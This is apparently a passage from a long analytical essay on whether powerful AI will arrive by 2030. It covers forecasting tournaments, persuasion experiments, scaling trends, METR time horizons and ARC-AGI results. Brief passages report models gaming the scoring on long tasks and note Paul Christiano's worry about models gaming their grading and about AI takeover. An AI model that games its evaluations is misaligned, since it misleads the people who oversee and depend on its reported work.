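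Recent results in mathematics also count against a strict barrier. Genewein and colleagues mention a computer-checked AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers. A proof of an open problem contains steps that nobody had put together before. A defender of the barrier can correctly reply that people posed the problem and defined its terms. But it is hard to draw a line between combining old concepts and inventing a new one. Newton's concept of force, for example, also built on earlier ideas. Stronger evidence against the barrier would be an AI introducing a definition that other researchers then find they need.

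Genewein and colleagues also discuss a related argument from Neil Lawrence. People can think much faster than they can speak or write, and Lawrence argues that this bottleneck forces them to form compact, deep concepts. A machine that exchanges data at enormous speed may never have to form such concepts, so the bottleneck would give people an advantage. The likely reply is that training imposes its own bottleneck, because a network has to fit what it learns from an enormous body of text into a limited number of weights. Genewein and colleagues note that models seem to pick up human abstractions this way, but they leave open whether that is enough.

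If the barrier is real, it would hold back single systems trained mainly on human writing, though perhaps not large groups of them. Developers could also train systems on raw sensor data and let them test their ideas in the world. New concepts would then arrive only as fast as experiments could be run, which could make progress much slower without setting a level at which it stops.

### How much room is there above a good forecaster?

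Some limits on AI performance come from the task itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real tasks are like chess, where human weaknesses leave machines much room to do better. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

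Their reasoning about forecasts is easy to see in a small example. Suppose that, on everything anyone could find out today, a president has a 70 per cent chance of re-election. The best possible forecast is 70 per cent, and it will look wrong three times in ten. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The ideal forecaster can expect a score of

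0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

and someone who says 60 per cent can expect

0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22

A forecaster who knows the exact odds has an average Brier score only 0.01 better than one who is ten percentage points off. This limits how much a superhuman forecaster could gain, and means that detecting a real advantage would take very many questions.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run some of the best direct comparisons of professional forecasters with automated ones, or bots, because both answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. That difference is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935), so it is no evidence that either side is better. The professionals had led by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by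 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus reports that their lead was down to 1.25 points by spring 2026, in a tournament with 297 scored questions and 173 bots. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that result ranged from a lead of more than two points for the bots to a lead of nearly five for the professionals.

The best human forecasters still have an edge over bots. In the summer tournament, four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot. But de Neufville, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). Bots are also doing well against a wider field. In August one was leading the Metaculus Cup, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with the company behind one such system.

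A second comparison uses superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, and the institute extrapolated their performance since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a snapshot of human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute admits that its extrapolation grows less reliable over time.

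Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price with each question and can copy it. Dominus (2026) checked 527 ForecastBench entrants in August and found that none, human or AI, reliably beat the price after correcting for the number of tests. Two forecasters who stay close to the price will get similar scores whatever their ability.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not get meaningfully ahead of trained people, and so far it has only matched them. A steadily improving system would also match people for a time as it passed human level. Bots made up nearly 19 points in a year and have gained about one since, which is too small a change to distinguish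 from chance, so the next few tournaments will be more informative than the last two. The eventual limit depends on how predictable events are, and there is no particular reason to think the best human forecasters have reached it.

### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is much clearer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

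The human side had a lot of help. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues themselves, were each paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
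|---|---|---|
| **Random members of the public** | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people** | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| **Elite debaters after coaching** | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Among the 275 people who argued against the AI in the first two experiments, the most persuasive moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9. So AI can be more persuasive than the best humans tested.

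The AI's advantage came from writing faster and at greater length. It wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across people and AI, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. At equal speed and length, then, the AI argued about as well as the best debaters, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor might expect. But nobody outside an experiment has to slow the AI down. DeepMind's assumption is about how well AI does the task, and typing speed is part of persuading someone by text.

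In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

These results don't quite test the prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because changing one's mind about a policy involves no sacrifice and giving a few pence to children in need involves very little. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were volunteers in paid online surveys, talking to strangers in text,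 and a friend or an experienced negotiator in the same room might do better. Listeners' attention and existing beliefs probably do limit persuasion, but in conversations like these the limit is above what expert humans achieve.

### Mathematical and physical limits

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that learning from data cannot feasibly produce human-like AI. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible (2024)* restates their problem and disputes the proof.

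The learner is given examples, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. It must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses appropriate behaviour more often than chance. If 10 out of 1,000 possible actions would be appropriate, chance is 1 per cent, and the program must do noticeably better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this is intractable, meaning roughly that the work grows explosively as situations get more complex. When n is 100, a method that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰, too many for any computer.

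*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* traces the error to an unjustified assumption about the examples. A result about every possible collection of situations and actions includes collections with no usable pattern. To apply it to AI, one would have to prove that human behaviour is among the hard cases, which requires a precise definition of "human-like". One would also have to account for the built-in tendencies of a particular learning system, which may suit the patterns in human behaviour very well.

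The theorem would also rule out things that language models already do. Beating chance by a noticeable margin is a low standard, and language models meet it every day in conversations on almost any subject. Van Rooij and colleagues regard current systems as "decoys", and success at any fixed size can't refute a theorem about what happens as problems grow. But the theorem also doesn't specify the size at which the difficulty starts, or give any reason to place the limit at the ability of the best humans.

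Intractability results usually concern the worst case, so they are a poor guide to whether AI will stop near human level. For example, no known method always finds the shortest route through a list of cities quickly. Delivery companies still plan good routes, because real maps are not the worst case and a route 1 per cent longer than the shortest is fine. Truly hard cases are hard for people too, because the human brain is a physical system with limited time and energy and has no known way round these results. People use shortcuts that work on the problems they actually meet. AI can do the same, and on many such problems it can examine far more possibilities than people can.

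Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence. All of them apply to people as well.

| Limit | What it rules out | How it applies to people |
|---|---|---|
| **Physics** | Signals faster than light, and unlimited computation or storage in a finite space | Nerve signals travel at around 100 metres a second at best, millions of times slower than light. |
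| **Real time** | Hurrying an experiment that nobody can simulate accurately | A human team waits just as long for a drug trial. |
| **Physical manipulation** | Building things instantly, or arranging matter in every conceivable way | People need the same materials and energy, and usually more time. |
| **Ignorance** | Exact prediction from incomplete or imprecise measurements | People work from the same measurements and can take in fewer of them. |
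| **Complexity** | Quick, exact solutions to every case of certain problems | Nobody has found a way for brains to escape this. |
| **Logic** | A method that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish | No person has such a method either. |

Some of these limits are far above the brain's level. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts would allow about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. By rough estimates, the brain's connections pass on about 10¹⁵ signals a second. Even if each signal did the work of a thousand erasures, physics would permit thousands of times more computation on the same power. Other limits may be close. For example, drug trials could hold back progress in medicine while progress in mathematics continued.

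The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer could simulate. If human insight depends on such physics, digital machines might never match some of what people do. Genewein and colleagues mention this as a dissent from the widely held view that a computer can in principle simulate any physical process. Penrose's idea would be a principled reason to expect a limit on AI tied to human abilities, but nobody has shown that the brain uses such physics. Mathematics, where Penrose expected human insight to have an advantage, is now one of AI's strongest subjects.

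### Is human intelligence general at all?

A final criticism, made by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, is that human intelligence is itself specialised, so it makes little sense to call AI "general" when it matches people. They argue that evolution fitted humans to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people think of themselves as general because they can't see what they are missing. They note that a program that is not especially hard to write can easily beat Magnus Carlsen, and conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards and that humans as a species are bad at it.

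Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points are sound, but Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what it can do in a lifetime.

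If human ability is a collection of skills that happened to help our ancestors survive, it would be odd for machines with a different history to stop improving at the human level. Goldfeder and colleagues want developers to aim for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important and do useful things that people can't.

They revive the doubt about whether a system that does many things can keep up with specialists. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem averages over all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn, and the problems people care about overlap a good deal. Learning to read, for example, helps with law, medicine and programming. A general system might well remain worse at chess than a dedicated engine, but it could still be better than Magnus Carlsen, so this would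 not amount to a human ceiling.

DeepMind's threshold for Exceptional AGI doesn't depend on humans being general in any deep sense. The comparison with skilled adults works equally well if the tasks are a small and unusual selection of what minds could do.

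## The case that powerful AI could arrive by 2030

Even if AI has no human ceiling, it could take a century to match the best specialists. People who think powerful AI could exist by 2030 rely on two kinds of evidence. First, the inputs to AI development have grown very fast, and more input has so far produced more ability. Second, researchers have measured what successive models can do, and if the trend continues, models will complete very long tasks within a few years.

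### Could current methods stall or lose out to something else?

Shah and colleagues consider two ways in which their assumption about the current paradigm could fail. Developers could "hit a wall", meaning that progress slows to an indefinite crawl before AI becomes capable of severe harm. Or a new approach could displace the present one. The team make six claims in reply, looking only as far ahead as 2030. Claims 1 to 3 are about the wall and claims 4 to 6 about displacement:

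1. Large increases in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency have driven AI progress over the long run.
2. These inputs can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for another five years.
3. More input will continue to produce meaningful gains in ability.
4. The current paradigm has a big head start in expertise and investment.
5. While it keeps delivering, companies have less reason to fund alternatives.
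6. No mature alternative shows anything like the same promise.

Past trends support the first claim. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. Algorithms also improved, so the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Multiplying the two rates gives effective compute growth of about elevenfold a year. In one example of algorithmic progress, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and cut its error rate by 60 per cent using ideas from the following three decades.

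Compute and ability could have risen together without one causing the other, since the field was also gaining money and talent in the same years. Scaling experiments are better evidence. Researchers train a series of models with different amounts of compute and data, then measure how well each predicts text. The prediction error falls along a smooth curve called a power law, which one team found held across a millionfold range. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same percentage of the remaining error. If that percentage were 10, a hundredfold increase would remove 19 per cent and a thousandfold increase 27 per cent. The gains are therefore dependable, but each one requires far more compute than the last.

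Shah and colleagues find "solid evidence" for the second claim, which depends on supplies of electricity, chips, data and money. By one calculation they cite, the laws of physics would allow computers to keep doubling in power every 18 months until about 2250, so physics is not the obstacle on this timescale.

The third claim is the weakest by DeepMind's own account. DeepMind calls the first claim "strongly supported" but finds only "reasonable support" for the third, "with some uncertainty". A scaling law predicts how well a model will guess the next word, but not when a model will be able to run a research project. DeepMind cites studies in which average benchmark scores were fairly predictable from training compute. Benchmarks are a closer proxy for research ability than next-word prediction, but still an incomplete one. DeepMind also argues that it would be surprising if a relationship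 that has held for so long stopped holding now. This is good evidence about the next model or two, but weaker evidence about the tenth. The third claim is also only that gains will be "meaningful", so all three claims could be true and Exceptional AGI could still arrive as late as 2040.

Current methods look less likely to be displaced in the short run. The cost of training a leading system grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, and companies would lose much of that investment if they changed course. But Shah and colleagues point out that as current methods become more expensive, a cheaper alternative becomes more valuable. They also concede that their case against unknown rivals is "not decisive", since science has had many paradigm shifts.

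But if a new approach displaced the current one, powerful AI would not necessarily arrive later. The new approach would have to overtake one that is itself improving quickly, so it might well bring the date forward. The switch would do more harm to DeepMind's safety plan, because many of the plan's methods might no longer apply. If progress stalled instead, there would be less danger for the plan to guard against.

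### How METR measures a time horizon

The argument from inputs does not establish a date, because nobody knows how much compute a given ability will require. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures abilities directly by comparing models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model itself may need only minutes for a task that takes a person a day.

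Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, which are mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. Where nobody has finished a task, METR estimates a time.
2. A model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
3. Analysts fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.

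One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It has the same shape as the Elo formula for chess, with a task in place of the opponent. Suppose that h is four hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks.

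Ordinary benchmarks stop being informative once models score close to 100 per cent, but a time horizon has no maximum. METR still has to keep finding longer tasks and people willing to do them. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 50 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 soon reached about 110 minutes.

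### From 27 hours to a working year

Horizons have since grown faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. As a rough check, growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The one-hour and 27-hour measurements used different tasks, so the two doubling times need not agree exactly.

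Suppose that the trend continues. The number of months until models reach a horizon of H hours is

months = D × log₂(H / 27)

where D is the doubling time in months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times 27, and log₂ 74 is 6.2. At 3.6 months each, 6.2 doublings take about 22 months and end in autumn 2028. At the older rate of seven months, they take about 43 months and end in mid-2030.

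A working year is an arbitrary target, because researchers have not agreed on a horizon that would amount to AGI. Other targets give other dates:

| Task length for a skilled person | Doublings from 27 hours | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One working month (167 hours)** | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| **One working year (2,000 hours)** | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
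| **Ten working years (20,000 hours)** | 9.5 | September 2029 | June 2032 |

Making the target 120 times longer delays the fast date by only two years, because exponential growth covers large multiples quickly. A bigger problem than the choice of target is that a horizon measures something different from DeepMind's bar, which covers a wide range of work. A system could finish year-long programming projects and still be mediocre at legal work.

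The doubling time matters more than the target, and there are reasons to doubt that it will stay at 3.6 months. Part of the recent speed probably came from devoting a larger share of training compute to reinforcement learning. Raising that share from 1 per cent to 50 per cent would give a fiftyfold increase, but a developer could do this only once. On the other hand, AI is now helping with AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

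### How far measurement errors could move the date

If METR's horizons are all too long by the same factor, the forecast date becomes later by a fixed number of months. If the true horizons were half as long, for example, the forecast would need one more doubling. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more, because it accumulates with every doubling.

The doubling time seems to be better measured than the time horizons themselves, which helps anyone extrapolating the trend. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human timings were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, or just over four months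 at the November rate. The doubling time could itself be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

In March 2026 METR (2026) explained that it had corrected a curve-fitting error. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, or about a third of a doubling. METR also warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to curve-fitting choices as models came close to completing all its tasks.

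The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This casts some doubt on the older part of the trend. The recent part is a better guide, because the best models since March 2025 have all been above the flat stretch. But nobody has tested whether difficulty still rises steadily at 2,000 hours.

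### Changed task sets

METR has had to replace its tasks as models mastered them, and the new tasks contributed to the faster trend. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. It had re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the older series, partly because some were no longer available. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later METR estimate of 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 104 to 158. At 89 days per doubling, the working-year date is May 2028, and at 129 days it is January 2029.

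*WeirdML Time Horizons* offers some check on whether METR's trend depends on its choice of tasks. It applies METR's idea to a separate set of machine-learning problems and finds that time horizons double every 4.8 months. It estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, while METR estimated about 12. The estimates differ threefold, but both benchmarks show horizons doubling in less than half a year.

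Individual estimates can be very noisy. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, though METR had changed the tasks again by then.

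### Half the time is not good enough

Few employers would keep a worker who failed at half of the assigned tasks, and the curve shows roughly how much longer higher reliability would take. With b equal to 1, a model's 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon, so it needs two more doublings to reach the same task length. Models would then complete year-long tasks 80 per cent of the time by about May 2029 at the fast rate, or September 2031 at the slow one. Reliability of 99 per cent would take 6.6 more doublings than 50 per cent, which gives dates of autumn 2030 and spring 2034. The 99 per cent dates are shaky, because few data show how the curve behaves so far from its middle.

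According to Metavert, METR finds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons grow at very similar rates. Models are therefore becoming reliable at longer tasks, but the 80 per cent horizon is not catching up with the 50 per cent horizon. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers also rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that had counted as successes, because the models had gamed the scoring.

How much a failure matters depends on the work. If a program has good tests, a user can discard a failed attempt and run the model again. Five independent attempts, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one success. Retrying is not an option in surgery, diplomacy or other work that allows only one attempt.

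### Mostly software

The most serious objection, and the first raised in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. They have clear instructions, and a computer can usually score the results. Models do noticeably worse without those advantages. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

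Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, quantifies the objection by comparing time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He estimates that OpenAI's models could reliably handle internal tasks of only about 12 minutes.

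If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would add five more doublings. With the two for 80 per cent reliability, AI would reach year-long real tasks in November 2030 at the fast rate and August 2034 at the slow one. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolated. In that case, the doubling time for real work is longer than METR's, and adding a fixed number of doublings will not correct for the difference. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence against a trend of several years, and his comparison relies on horizons inferred from other test scores rather than on METR's direct measurements. Still, his figures are about real work, which is what the forecasts are meant to predict.

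METR does not think the best models are close to replacing a research laboratory. It tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release in November and found it a substantial step above its predecessor on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development (METR, 2026). METR was not paid for the work, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

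None of this makes powerful AI by 2030 implausible. Software is a large field, and AI research is largely software, so AI that could do only software work might still speed up progress in other kinds of work. But the objection weakens the inference from "models will write a year's worth of code" to "models will match top specialists in most occupations", which the trend alone does not support.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

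The Epoch Capabilities Index, a wider measure from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses the whole pattern of scores to estimate how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is, so it can rate a new model even when older tests have become too easy for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Models without that training have improved by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. Another four years at 14 points a year would add 56 points, nearly three times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

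The index's straight-line rise is compatible with the exponential growth of METR's horizons. At METR's November rate, horizons double 3.3 times a year, so each doubling would correspond to about four points on the index.

Progress on both measures also sped up in 2024. Epoch AI dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its index to April of that year and a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's horizons to October, and links both to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The agreement between the two measures strengthens the evidence, but they share a weakness. Epoch AI warns that the metrics on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have focused their training. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. The index also has no score that marks AGI, so it can't be used to predict when AGI will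 arrive either.

### Who expects powerful AI by 2030

Several people with close knowledge of the technology hold short timelines, but they are not all predicting the same thing.

Demis Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, and he sets a high bar for it. Very few people could pass his Einstein test, so in that respect his bar is above the 99th percentile. He runs the AI laboratory of a company that is spending heavily on AI and benefits if investors expect the spending to pay off. That is a reason to discount his confidence somewhat, though he sees unreleased systems outsiders don't.

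In 2011 Shane Legg, who co-wrote DeepMind's safety paper, published a forecast for human-level AI with an average date of 2028. In October 2023 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50 per cent chance of AGI by then. By AGI, Legg means a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is a much lower bar than Exceptional AGI. He has the same commercial interest as Hassabis, but his forecast has barely changed since 2011, so it can't be a response to the current investment boom.

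In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He did not give a date for AGI or define a level of ability, but an AI that could take over would have to be extremely capable, so he must think there is a substantial chance of such systems by late 2029. Christiano, who founded the research centre from which METR later split off, worries that training teaches models to game their grading instead of helping people.

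The earliest date is for superintelligence, the most demanding standard. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported for the news site Defense One that experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027. That date is the early end of a range rather than a best guess. METR's horizons don't support it by themselves. If they doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach only about 350 hours, or roughly nine working weeks, by the end of 2027. The report connects the early date with AI speeding up research and potentially creating a runaway loop, which would require progress to become much faster than the current trend.

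## The case that powerful AI will take longer

People who doubt that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 disagree with DeepMind about different things. Some think current models lack basic abilities, such as learning on the job, and that more computation won't supply them. Ege Erdil, a forecaster who now works at DeepMind, has argued, based on revenue and computing power, that AI is decades away from doing all the work people can do remotely. Others expect models to become very capable quickly but think offices, hospitals and governments will take much longer to change.

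### What current models may lack

Language models lack continual learning, the ability to keep getting better at a job through experience, as a new employee does for months. A model's weights stop changing when training ends. It can learn from its context, the text it is currently working with, but that learning doesn't carry over to the next conversation. Shah and colleagues concede that even learning within a context lags behind what people can do.

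Critics add that models need far more examples than people to learn something new. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving cars have needed millions of miles of practice.

They also doubt that models can carry out very long tasks or recover when a plan goes wrong. Suppose a model has a 99 per cent chance of getting through each day of a 250-day project without a mistake that would ruin it if left uncorrected. If the model corrects none of its mistakes, its chance of finishing is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If it notices and corrects nine in ten, the chance rises to 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. Noticing mistakes can therefore matter more over a long project than skill at any single step. METR's time horizons are rising fast, but they are weak evidence about projects of this length. Cotra pointed out in March 2026 that METR had far fewer very long tasks than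 short ones, and that the human times for the long ones were more often guesses.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, because predicting text doesn't teach them how the physical world behaves. In late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build "world models", which predict how an environment will respond so that a system can plan its actions. He disagrees with companies that rely on ever larger language models, but less so with DeepMind, whose assumption about the current paradigm would also cover a learned world model. The disagreement is over how long changing the design would take.

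Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind think progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but they say the current paradigm may equally well reach its "natural" limits by then.

### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, another long-standing critic of the idea that bigger language models are enough, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns something unfamiliar. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, a system that knows a great deal but learns slowly isn't AGI.

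Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the one rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's public contest, gives the best score as 24 per cent, at a computing cost of 20 cents a puzzle. The report also argued that models reasoned well mainly where their training had covered the relevant knowledge. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent and that three other teams passed 85 per cent.

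ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, tests something closer to what critics say models can't do. It puts a system into a simple turn-based game without instructions. The system has to work out what the controls do and what the goal might be, then plan a way to reach it. People can solve every game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the leading models that spring, scored below 1 per cent. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6's July score of 7.8 per cent "scandalous". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September, or 99.9 per cent with different software around it.

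| Model | Date in 2026 | Score with ARC Prize's standard software | Score with software that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7** | Spring | Below 1% | – |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | July | 7.8% | – |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | December | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning with them. With the standard software, a run at the maximum reasoning setting cost about $26,000, compared with about $48,000 at the medium setting, because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned more before each one.

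This is a serious problem for the claim that models of this kind can't explore, form a model of an unfamiliar environment or plan in it. But the comparison is with the median tester, who is far below DeepMind's bar. It also counts only moves made in the game, not the huge amount of text and practice used to train the model beforehand. That training might not matter to an employer, who cares how quickly the system picks up a new job, but it would matter in fields with little data to train on.

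Gary Marcus has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds explicit, symbolic models of the world, so GPT-6 Astra's methods pleased him. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the system impressive but denies that success on ARC-AGI proves it is AGI. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended, real-world tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, offers some support for that view, reporting that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

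### Can notes replace learning?

The two score columns differ mainly in what a model can remember. ARC Prize's standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other kind of software also preserves the reasoning behind earlier moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. With preserved reasoning and condensing both turned on, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. Forgetting therefore caused part of the apparent inability to learn.

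*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns during a game only through its context and its own files, without changing the model's weights. It tries a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and scripts it might reuse. It keeps these files when its context fills up and it has to start a new one. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard in a nine-hour run on a single graphics processor. Another team won first prize for a paper in which the model writes code to search a complete history of what it saw and did.

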